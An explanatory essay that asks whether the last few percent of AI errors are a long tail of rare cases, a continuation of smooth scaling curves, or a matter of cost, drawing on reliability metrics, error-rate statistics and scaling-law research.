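# Do the last few percent of AI errors differ in kind from missing abilities?

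## What the question means and how the last errors are measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now find new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but often the same models get simple questions wrong. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper about spanning trees (the smallest sets of links that keep a whole network connected), credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with the first version of its algorithm and with a hardness result, an argument that limits how well any fast method can do. The human authors then simplified both. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) describes how its author gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that covered only networks in which every point links to every other, and got back one that covered networks in general. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis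 and colleagues showed leading models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong.

AI systems often improve quickly from poor results to 90 or 95 percent correct on a task, then keep making some mistakes for a long time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that models went from 40 percent to more than 80 percent in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real bugs in public software. Anthropic expects progress to slow near the top of such a test because only the hardest problems remain. People disagree about what the last mistakes are. Some see a long tail, an enormous number of rare and dissimilar cases that larger models will not fix. Others think the error rate has been falling smoothly all along, and these mistakes are what is left. Still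 others think consistent performance is a separate property that developers have to train for directly.

Much of the practical interest in the last few percent of errors comes from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model that is right 96 to 98 percent of the time can still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If one wrong step ruins the task and errors are independent, an agent with 96 percent accuracy per step will more likely than not have failed by the 17th step. At 98 percent accuracy, this happens by the 35th step, and at 99.9 percent by the 693rd. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so these figures are somewhat pessimistic.

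The error rate is the share of attempts that a system gets wrong. A nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate. Going from 90 to 99 percent correct is one nine, and so is going from 99 to 99.9. The first step is ten times as large in percentage points (9 points against 0.9), but both steps remove nine tenths of the mistakes that someone has to fix. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data or computation.

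A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. It is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which leading models had passed 90 percent. Anthropic warns that large improvements in a model can show up as tiny changes in a saturated score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) passes on advice from Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, that the top model should score somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent on a good test at launch, and that a test where it scores 80 percent is already obsolete. This is sensible advice for tracking what models can newly do, but it means that researchers tend to abandon a test at about the point where the last errors could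 be studied, so there is less evidence on those errors than the volume of published scores suggests.

### What "differs in kind" can mean

The claim that the last errors differ in kind from missing abilities can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the last errors have a different cause. A model that had never learned to count would miscount the mugs in most pictures, and the remedy would be to teach it counting. A model that counts correctly in nineteen pictures out of twenty can evidently count, so its error in the twentieth needs another explanation, perhaps an unusual arrangement of objects or bad luck in the partly random way that models choose their words. The claim is hard to make precise because there is no fixed rule for how broad a single ability is. Someone can always reply that counting mugs through steam is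 a separate ability, which the model lacks. The claim therefore needs evidence beyond the error itself, such as the same model getting the same question right on another try.

A different claim is that scaling stops removing the errors. If so, the error rate levels off above zero, or even rises, as more resources go into a model. This claim is only about how the error rate changes with resources, so it can be true whatever causes the errors, and a person could establish it without finding the cause.

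The remaining possibility is that scaling does remove the errors but costs more than anyone will pay. If each further nine of accuracy, such as the step from 90 to 99 percent, took a hundred times as much computation, errors would keep falling by the same rule, with no change of cause and no plateau. But a developer who can just afford 90 percent may never afford 99.9 percent, which would take ten thousand times as much computation. From the outside this can look exactly like a plateau, because nobody runs the experiment that would show otherwise.

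The last errors could also have a cause of their own and still shrink with scaling, because larger models might turn out steadier as well as more able. The practical advice depends on which claim is true. If the curve flattens, more spending on scaling is wasted and developers need another method. If the only obstacle is the price, cheaper chips or more efficient training could remove it. Later sections test each claim on its own evidence: repeated attempts and the errors they expose, the shape of scaling curves, and estimates of what each extra nine of reliability costs.

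### One attempt and several

Developers usually publish a model's pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so other scores cover repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, read "pass to the k", is the chance that all k succeed. El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70 percent of the time. Its pass@3 is about 97 percent (1 − 0.3³), and its pass^3 is 34.3 percent (0.7³). Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a program that proposes several solutions for a person to choose from, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time.

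These measures can distinguish between models with the same pass@1 score. For example, two models might both score 90 percent on single attempts at a hundred questions. Model A always answers the same ninety correctly and always fails the other ten. Model B has a 10 percent chance of failing any question on each attempt. Their results differ when each model gets four attempts at every question.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
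|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which always fails the same tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B, which fails every question a tenth of the time | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

Repeated attempts don't change Model A's results. For Model B, the chance of four failures in a row is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand, so its pass@4 is 99.99 percent. Its chance of four successes in a row is 0.9⁴, or 65.6 percent. Model A makes only persistent errors, which are errors on questions that a model gets wrong on every or nearly every attempt, while Model B makes only intermittent errors, on questions that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

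The two models also need different remedies. If each model answers every question five times and submits its most common answer, Model B goes wrong on fewer than 1 percent of questions, because at least three of its five attempts would have to fail. Voting adds a whole nine to Model B's reliability without changing the model, though it takes five times the computation per question. Model A gains nothing from voting, however many votes it casts. To fix its errors, someone has to change the model or give it a tool or information that it lacked.

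Real models fall between these extremes, and a little algebra shows where the limits are. Let pᵢ be a model's chance of success on question i. Then:

- pass@1 is the average of pᵢ over all the questions;
- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ;
- pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ.

Raising each question's success rate to the fourth power and then averaging generally gives a higher result than raising the average success rate to the fourth power. Calculating a pass^4 of 65.6 percent from a published score of 90 percent therefore assumes that the model behaves like Model B. With a pass@1 of 90 percent, the true pass^4 can be anywhere from 65.6 to 90 percent, and measuring it requires repeated attempts at each question.

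In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) had agents do errands in simulated apps for things like email and payments. They ran 13 of the models they tested four times on every task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 92.5 percent of single attempts, and 9 percent of the tasks gave mixed results, meaning it solved them at least once but not every time. If it had failed evenly across tasks, as Model B does, about 27 percent of tasks would have given mixed results, so its failures were clearly concentrated on particular tasks. The totals are consistent with anywhere from about 1 to about 5 percent of tasks failing all four times, depending on how often the mixed ones failed. When Lia and Roy Dipta planted hazards in the same apps, such as a message from a third party contradicting the user's wishes, the share of tasks with mixed results rose to 27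 percent.

Different models can make the same error on every attempt. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a long library shelf with the question of whether two more white books would fit on it. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Shown horses pulling ploughs, all three models said on every attempt that the chains were slack, when they were taut. Elorian picked these pictures for display, so they don't show how common such errors are. They do show that two of the models from the mathematical papers above make some mistakes that persist when they try again. A persistent failure may also come from a label error, which is a test question whose official answer is wrong or whose wording is ambiguous. When a leading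 model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic suspects a problem with the task before it suspects one with the model.

### Why small error rates are hard to measure

The rarer the errors, the more attempts it takes to see any. Suppose that a model answers n questions without a single mistake. Its true error rate may still be above zero, since the clean run may be luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the customary 95 percent confidence, statisticians rule out any p that would give such a run less than a 5 percent chance, so the largest p that survives is the solution of

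(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After a hundred answers without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Showing that a model is 99.9 percent accurate takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and each further nine takes ten times as many. If the model makes one mistake, the number of trials needed rises from 3,000 to about 4,700.

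Comparing two good models is just as hard. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent makes five mistakes on average in a 500-question test, but it could easily make as few as one or as many as nine, for a score between 98.2 and 99.8 percent. A model with half that error rate makes 2.5 mistakes on average, so the worse model will quite often score as well or better.

With so few attempts, it is also hard to tell persistent errors from intermittent ones. If a model fails a question four times out of four, its true chance of success on that question could still be as high as 53 percent by the same 5 percent standard (because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05). Averages over a whole benchmark are informative, but judging any single question takes many more than four attempts.

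The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, and repeated trials on one set of questions are independent in only a limited sense. If a model answers 300 questions ten times each without an error, those 3,000 trials are good evidence that it is reliable on those 300 questions. They are much weaker evidence about questions outside the test, because the model may have persistent errors on questions the test didn't include. For that purpose n is 300 and the bound is 1 percent. Similar questions reduce the effective n further. The test with the coffee mugs has 544 questions, which suggests a bound of about 0.55 percent after one perfect run, but Kelly and colleagues wrote them as 136 families of four close variants. If a model gets the variants in a family either all right or all wrong, the test has only 136 independent questions, and the bound after a perfect run is 2.2 percent.

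## The view that the last errors are a long tail of special cases

People who hold the long-tail view think that most of the remaining errors occur in cases nobody thought to include in a test, and that there are too many such cases to collect. Much of this thinking comes from self-driving cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He described what followed as a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and he thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years. He said that a product used in the real world runs into "all these different pockets of behavior that need patching."

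Stop signs were one such pocket. Roboflow (2020), a company that sells computer-vision tools, describes a conference talk in which Karpathy showed signs half hidden behind other objects, signs on unusual mountings, signs that did not require the car to stop, and signs on school buses and swinging gates, which apply only some of the time. "You cannot do just 95 percent," he told the audience. To find more examples, Tesla's engineers wrote rules that ran in customers' cars and picked out scenes worth adding to the training data. Tesla had 221 of these rules at one point, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

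Jason Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, applies the same idea to AI systems that write software. He thinks people who see a 90 percent reliable agent expect the last 10 percent to take another tenth of the time and money. In his experience with software that must not fail, going from 90 to 99 percent is "just as hard as it was to get to 90%", and the step to 99.9 percent is just as hard again. He suspects that coding agents will make most economic sense with a human checking their work.

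### The argument in steps

Neither Karpathy nor Gorman lays the view out formally, but the argument behind it goes roughly like this:

1. Models learn common cases first, because the training data has many examples of them.
2. The cases that a good model still gets wrong are therefore mostly rare.
3. Rare cases have little in common, so a fix for one does not cover the next.
4. Developers don't learn of many rare cases until one of them causes a failure.
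5. Progress therefore turns from general learning, where one improvement removes many errors, into repairing cases one at a time.

The claim that models learn common cases first has good support. When Karpathy wrote nanochat, a small open copy of the ChatGPT pipeline, he found that the coding models of 2025 were good at boilerplate but kept trying to replace his own routine for coordinating eight graphics processors with the standard one that most programmers use. He concluded that they were "not very good at code that has never been written before." Models can now do much more unfamiliar work, as the new spanning-tree algorithm from Claude Opus 5.5 shows. This doesn't refute the claim, but it suggests that a case can stop being hard without becoming common.

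The claim that the remaining errors are rare cases is hard to test because some of its supporters make it true by definition. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman calls anything under-represented in a car's training data an edge case, however common it is on the road, and says that a car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case unless its equipment is faulty. Under that definition, no error could count against the long-tail view. The definition also fits badly with intermittent errors. If a model gets a question wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday, missing training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same data was missing on both days.

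Koopman has better arguments for the claim that rare cases have little in common. Many of his examples are new combinations of familiar things. A pedestrian with a hand on a fixed stop sign will probably cross the road and leave, so the car should wait and then go. A construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole wants the car to stay put until the sign turns. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are combined. The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a failure. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, far more than anyone could check by hand. The essay's own figure is 100⁶, or a trillion, which is too high because it counts the same six subsystems in a different order as a new case. A commenter on the essay raises a more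 serious objection, that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. If a few thousand combinations cause nearly all the trouble, engineers can fix those and ignore the rest.

How much engineers gain by fixing failures therefore depends on how the failures are spread across different kinds. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first car's surprises come in 100 kinds, each turning up once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the engineers will see every kind about ten times, and with luck they can fix them all. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, each turning up once every 100 billion miles. In the same billion miles, the engineers will see only 1 percent of the kinds, and fixing all of those raises the distance between surprises from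 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

A developer can tell which situation they are in from the list of failures, but not from the error rate alone, because both cars have the same error rate before the repairs. Each car has about a thousand surprises during the test, but the first car's are nearly all repeats and the second car's are nearly all new. Developers could therefore test the long-tail view against their own records, provided they agree beforehand on what counts as the same kind of failure.

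### Why rare cases are hard to learn

Even when a rare case is in the training data, a model may learn little from it. Training adjusts a neural network in many small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples, works out how changing the network would improve its answer to each one, and applies the average of those changes, called the gradient. If one example in a million shows a dangerous event and each batch holds a thousand examples, about 999 of every 1,000 batches will contain no such event.

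Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, give this problem a mathematical form. They divide the training data into rare, safety-critical events and ordinary ones, and assume that the changes suggested by the ordinary examples cancel out on average. The ordinary examples then add no information about the rare events, but they do add noise. Liu and Feng define the rarity r of the events as −log₁₀ of their share of the data, so one in a million has a rarity of 6. They prove that

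variance of the gradient from all the data ≥ 10ʳ × variance of the gradient from the rare events alone.

For one-in-a-million events, a gradient computed from all the examples is at least a million times as noisy as one that leaves out the ordinary examples. The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. They note that existing methods for unbalanced data can work when common examples outnumber rare ones by up to about a thousand to one, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

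The factor of 10ʳ also depends on the assumption that ordinary examples produce about as large a correction to the network as rare ones. Liu and Feng expect this to hold best at the start of training, when the network's settings are still close to random. But the last errors are dealt with late in training, when a network that already handles ordinary driving well gets only small corrections from it. The noise at that stage could therefore be much lower than the theorem suggests.

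The curse of rarity supports only part of the long-tail argument. Liu and Feng write that it is "not essential" whether the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail. Their theorem would apply just as well to a single kind of event that never varied and happened once in a million miles. It explains why rare cases are hard to learn from raw data, but gives no reason to think that they differ from each other. It also suggests a general remedy, which is to pick out the rare events and train on them, though this is difficult in practice. In a longer, earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that a collection of crashes would not be enough, because the network must also be trained on near misses in which the car did the right thing.

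Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a theory of why models have to learn rare cases one by one. He treats each category in a dataset as a mixture of many small groups. Pictures of birds, for example, include different species seen from different angles and in different surroundings. He assumes that a learner may be unable to label a group correctly until it has seen one of its members. If the dataset has n examples and the group sizes follow a long tail, many groups will appear exactly once. Some of these make up about one in n of future cases, so they are worth remembering. Others are so rare that the learner will probably never meet them again. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, so the learner has to memorise both to get close to the lowest possible error.

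Feldman's main result gives the price of not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong.

Here τ₁ is the expected share of future cases that come from a group, given that the group appeared once in the data. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the training examples are then the only one from their group. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate, which is about 15 percent with ten equally common labels.

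To test whether real networks learn this way, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 image classifiers, each on a random 70 percent of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then compared classifiers that had seen a particular photograph with those that had not. For 1,462 test images, or 2.92 percent of the test set, having seen a particular memorised training photograph raised the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. For 1,298 of these images, only one training photograph had such an effect, and it usually looked very similar to the test image. The classifiers therefore did learn from single examples, but this made a large difference on only a small part of the test. The 2.92 percent are also images that memorisation helped the classifiers get right, so the figure does not show how many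 of their remaining errors were rare cases. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets.

### What "the same amount of work" implies

Karpathy's rule has a simple mathematical form. If every nine takes the same effort w, then after a total effort of W the error rate is

E = 10^(−W/w).

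The rule that the error rate falls exponentially with effort is relatively hopeful for this subject, and people who repeat it often make it more pessimistic. The Technium's *The March of Nines* begins with the "workplace folklore" that each nine takes as much work as the one before. It then mentions technologists who say each nine takes ten times as much effort as the last, and ends by predicting that the nines Waymo still needs will take as much investment as everything spent so far. The three versions soon lead to very different totals, shown here in multiples of the effort for the first nine.

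| Accuracy | Each nine costs the same | Each nine costs as much as all earlier ones together | Each nine costs ten times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 4 | 111 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 8 | 1,111 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 16 | 11,111 |

Under Karpathy's rule, a project that had reached five nines would need a fifth of its effort so far to reach the sixth. If each nine takes as much effort as all the earlier ones together, the project would have to repeat all its effort so far. In both of the harsher versions, unlike under Karpathy's rule, the error rate roughly follows a power law, in which multiplying the effort by a fixed factor always divides the error by a fixed factor. Gorman also mixes the versions. He describes the steps as equally hard, yet writes that beyond a certain quality "effort rises exponentially towards infinity." With equal steps, perfection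 is still unreachable, but cutting errors a millionfold takes only six times the effort of cutting them tenfold.

The meaning of "work" matters a good deal here. Nikhil Mungel, in a guest post for VentureBeat, takes it to mean engineering effort, and most of what he recommends concerns the system around the model, such as checks on its output, limited retries and approval by a human. Karpathy doesn't define the word. In the same interview he describes rebuilding a digit-recognising network from 1989 with the algorithms of 33 years later. The newer algorithms halved its error, which is about a third of a nine, and to go further he needed ten times the training data and much longer training. He concludes that algorithms, data and computing all have to improve together. If they do, work is not a single quantity that could stay the same for each nine.

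Whether Karpathy's rule holds for Koopman's second car depends on how work is measured. Suppose that its engineers fix every kind of surprise perfectly the first time it appears. The share of kinds still unseen after m miles is e^(−m/M), where M is the 100 billion miles between appearances of any one kind. Each nine therefore takes M × ln 10, or about 230 billion miles, so the rule holds exactly when work is measured in miles. It fails when work is measured in repairs, because the first nine takes 90,000 repairs, the second 9,000 and the third 900.

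This result depends on all the kinds being equally rare. In a real long tail, some are much rarer than others. The more frequent ones turn up early, the rest take longer and longer to appear, and each nine needs more miles than the last. If "work" means data, a developer who only collects and patches failures should therefore do worse than Karpathy's rule predicts. If Tesla's nines did take equal effort, its engineers must have been getting better at finding or fixing rare cases. But Karpathy offers no measurements, and his count of two or three nines is a guess. Even a steady pace over five years would not prove steady effort, since the team, the fleet and the computers could all have grown in that time.

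### From rare and dissimilar to resistant to scaling

Even if the remaining errors are rare cases with little in common, scaling may still reduce them. The assumption that it won't is the weakest step in the argument. Feldman's own model suggests that a learner that memorises what it sees will handle more of the rare cases as the dataset grows, because a larger dataset contains members of more groups. Nobody has to fix each case separately. A long tail can even produce a smooth curve. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) use a simplified mathematical model to prove that when the frequencies follow a power law, an upper limit on the error also falls as a power of the amount of data. The next section discusses this kind of result.

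Whether two cases are dissimilar also depends on the model. Feldman remarks that his groups need not match any category people would recognise, because they come from how the learning algorithm represents the data. A stop sign behind a branch and one on a swinging gate may have little in common when a network represents them as colours and edges, but a network that represents what a sign is for could treat them as one case. Patel suggested something similar to Karpathy: self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which large language models now bring with them, so nobody has to train a car specially for a person waving it down the road. Karpathy was unconvinced, because he thought it unclear how much of this comes without extra work and did not expect "magical generalization completely out of the box." They disagree about how well models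 apply what they have learned to new cases, and counting unusual events on roads won't settle that.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can handle rare things in combinations it has never seen. They trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest, and then tested them on sets of three that included a 9, most of which had never appeared in training. A network that processed each digit separately before adding did well, while one that processed all three as a single image did much worse. In another test, they added unusual written characters that each appeared only once in training. The networks that processed characters separately could handle two of these together, as long as they had memorised both. So a network does not always need to see each combination in training, although this may depend on its design. This task is much easier than interpreting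 Koopman's stop signs, because a 9 always adds nine to the total, whereas the meaning of a stop sign depends on who is holding it. Zhou and colleagues also used small networks and toy data, so their results show that this kind of generalisation is possible but do not show how much of it larger models achieve on real roads.

Human drivers are the best reason to doubt that rare, varied events must be hard to learn. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and they list better generalisation and reasoning among the ways to overcome the curse of rarity. Koopman agrees that people usually muddle through situations they have never met. He once slowed down for a dog in the road because something about the scene felt risky, then noticed that it was standing on its hind legs and worked out that it was straining against a leash he couldn't see. He thinks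 machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly at best. If he is right about the cars he studies, the obstacle is a general ability that they lack, and better models could acquire it even if events on the road stayed just as rare and varied.

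## The view that error falls along one smooth curve

People who hold the smooth-curve view think that the last errors are just what is left of the earlier ones. Whatever took a model from 50 to 90 percent correct will also take it from 90 to 99 percent, given enough resources, and progress near the top looks slow mainly because a percentage has nowhere left to go. Most of the evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of training runs of different sizes. The usual form is

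error = floor + A/C^a.

C is the resource, which may be computation, training examples, or the model's size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The floor is the error that would remain however large C became. A sets the size of the removable part, and the exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks. Multiplying the resource by ten divides the removable part by 10^a. With an exponent of 0.5, removing nine tenths of the removable error takes 100 times the resource. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes ten billion times the resource, so that curve is of little use to a developer even though it is just as smooth.

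Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, traces the floor to information missing from the input. A person could sometimes supply it, for example by showing the model the rest of a codebase, but nobody could when the right answer depends on a reader's taste. Arithmetic and fully specified programming problems contain all the information needed, so in theory they have no floor. The theory only shows that the information is there, though, and a real model might never learn to use it.

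### Where the formula came from

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on increasing portions of the data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Error fell as a power law in all four, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not change its exponent. They expected each curve to level off eventually, partly because of mislabelled examples, but none of the curves for their real tasks had done so.

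OpenAI's Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured next-word loss, a penalty that is larger the less probability a model gave to the word that actually came next. Each doubling of model size multiplied the loss by about 0.95, which is an exponent of 0.076. They saw no bend at the upper end, though they noted that the curve must flatten eventually. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

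loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. They interpreted 1.69 as the unpredictability of text itself.

Much of the gap between the two exponents for model size, 0.076 and 0.34, comes from the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve that falls toward zero, while Hoffmann and colleagues first subtracted a floor of 1.69. With unlimited data, the total loss in the second formula falls with a local exponent of about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, which bracket Kaplan's 0.076. Over the range that both teams studied, a slow power law without a floor therefore looks much like a faster one with a floor. The two curves diverge only further along, where the last errors are.

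Fitting a curve well is also easier than predicting with it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues describes their own runs well, but its predictions get worse the further they go beyond the amount of computation used for the fit.

A flat stretch of curve does not prove that error has a floor. When Hestness and colleagues trained speech recognisers on more and more audio, one with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend for much longer. The small models had run out of capacity, and someone who tested only one of them could have mistaken its limit for a limit of the task.

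### Why exponents for loss do not carry over to task error

The best-known exponents are for next-word loss and give little indication of how fast a model's mistakes on a task will disappear. Hestness and colleagues scored the same image classifiers on the same pictures in three ways. The exponent was 0.309 for the share of pictures where the first guess was wrong, 0.488 for the share where the right label was missing from the top five guesses, and 0.35 for the loss. If those trends continued, cutting the error rate tenfold would take about 1,700 times the data by the first measure and about 110 times by the second.

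Average loss also depends mostly on text a model predicts badly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the loss of several language models on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits. A loss of 5 bits means the model gave the right token a one in 32 chance. The average can therefore fall a long way while the answers a model nearly always gets right hardly change.

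Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that compounding errors distort the relation further. On a task with 100 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises success on the whole task from 37 to 90 percent, and raising it to 99.99 percent brings task success to 99 percent. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on the task. Near perfect accuracy, the relation becomes simple again, because the error rate of a task with r steps is about r times the error rate of a single step and falls with the same exponent.

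Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data on how well loss predicts task performance. They found a close fit to a linear trend only 39 percent of the time, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that even the power law in next-word loss has no settled explanation, and that explanations of power laws in other error measures are hard to extend to it. Defending the smooth-curve view for task errors therefore requires evidence from task errors.

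### The log-odds test

Accuracy cannot rise in a straight line for ever, because it stops at 100 percent. Researchers therefore often fit an S-curve against the logarithm of compute, on which every tenfold increase is a step of the same length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, puts models and tests on one scale and calculates each score from the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, using an S-curve. The standard S-curve, called the logistic, is easiest to understand through the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

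accuracy/error = (C/C₀)^s.

C₀ is the compute at which the model gets half the questions right, and s is the steepness. When C is much larger than C₀, accuracy is close to 1, so the error is close to (C₀/C)^s. The upper end of the S-curve is therefore a power law with exponent s and no floor.

Taking the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer turns the whole S-curve into a straight line, on which equal gains in percentage points can cover different distances. Going from 10 to 50 percent correct multiplies the odds by 9, and so does going from 50 to 90. Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies them by 11, which is only 9 percent farther on the logarithmic scale. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies them by about 10.

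Suppose that models score 10, 50 and 90 percent on a test as compute rises tenfold each time. The odds of a correct answer grow ninefold at each step, so on the smooth-curve view the next two models should score 98.8 and 99.86 percent. If the next model scored 95 percent instead, the odds would only have roughly doubled, and the line of log-odds against log-compute would have a gentler slope at the top. This would happen if scaling removed the last errors more slowly. If scores then stayed at 95 percent, the line would have hit a ceiling, as it would if scaling didn't remove those errors at all.

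But the logistic is not the only S-curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly with −log(accuracy) = A/C^a. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives a curve of the same shape by assuming that an answer needs many tokens and that each is correct independently of the others. Like the logistic, this curve ends in a power law, but its lower half is steeper than its upper half. The table compares the two curves, with the increase in log compute from 10 to 50 percent accuracy set to 1.

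| Improvement in accuracy | Logistic curve | Curve with −log(accuracy) = A/C^a |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 90% | 1 | 1.57 |
| 90% to 99% | 1.09 | 1.96 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 1.05 | 1.92 |

If the second curve is correct, the step from 90 to 99 percent is almost twice as long as the step from 10 to 50 percent, even though the same curve covers both. The line would bend on a log-odds plot, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the last errors differ in kind. Comparing one nine with the next is safer, because successive nines are about equally long on both curves. However, researchers have the least data in that range.

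Results from the middle of the range don't settle the shape of the curve. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed AI agents as they learned from working on 134 tasks, mostly for 12 hours. A logistic curve in the logarithm of time fitted the average score better than several other S-curves and much better than a straight line. The fit improved as more tasks were averaged, so some of the smoothness comes from the averaging. But in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), an S-curve and a straight line both fit the observed scores well. The straight line must fail at some point because it would eventually pass 100 percent, but that point can't be determined from these scores.

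The choice of formula can also settle the question in advance. The logistic curve above always levels off at 100 percent, so fitting it can't reveal a lower ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead uses an S-curve with an adjustable ceiling. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) applies the formula with a floor to task error and gets ceilings near the maximum score, within the uncertainty. However, a fit with an adjustable ceiling may produce a lower ceiling from noise.

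### How a long tail produces a smooth curve

The smooth-curve view may seem to require that errors resemble each other, but a long tail of unrelated cases can give exactly the same curve. Number the cases from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that:

1. Case k makes up a share of all questions proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is above zero.
2. The model learns the cases one at a time, commonest first, and always answers the ones it has learned correctly.
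3. It fails on all the rest.

Once the model has learned the n most common cases, its error rate is the combined share of all the rarer ones. Summing k^−(1+a) from k = n + 1 to infinity gives approximately n^−a/a, so the error rate is proportional to n^−a. This is a power law in the number of cases learned, with exponent a and no floor.

The rarest case a model has learned determines how much data it needed. Among D training examples, case n appears about D × n^−(1+a) times, up to a constant. If the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a case, D must grow in proportion to n^(1+a) for it to learn case n. The error rate after learning the first n cases is proportional to n^(−a), which makes it proportional to D^(−a/(1+a)).

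With a = 1, the most common case makes up 61 percent of all questions, the second 15 percent and the third 7 percent. The error rate is about 0.61/n. The table assumes that seeing a case once is enough to learn it.

| Error rate | Cases learned | Training examples needed | Share of remaining errors from the commonest unlearned case |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 6 | about 60 | 13% |
| 1% | 61 | about 6,000 | 1.6% |
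| 0.1% | 608 | about 600,000 | 0.16% |

Each additional nine of accuracy takes ten times as many cases and about 100 times as much data. It would take about 32 times as much data if a were 2, and 1,000 times as much if a were 0.5.

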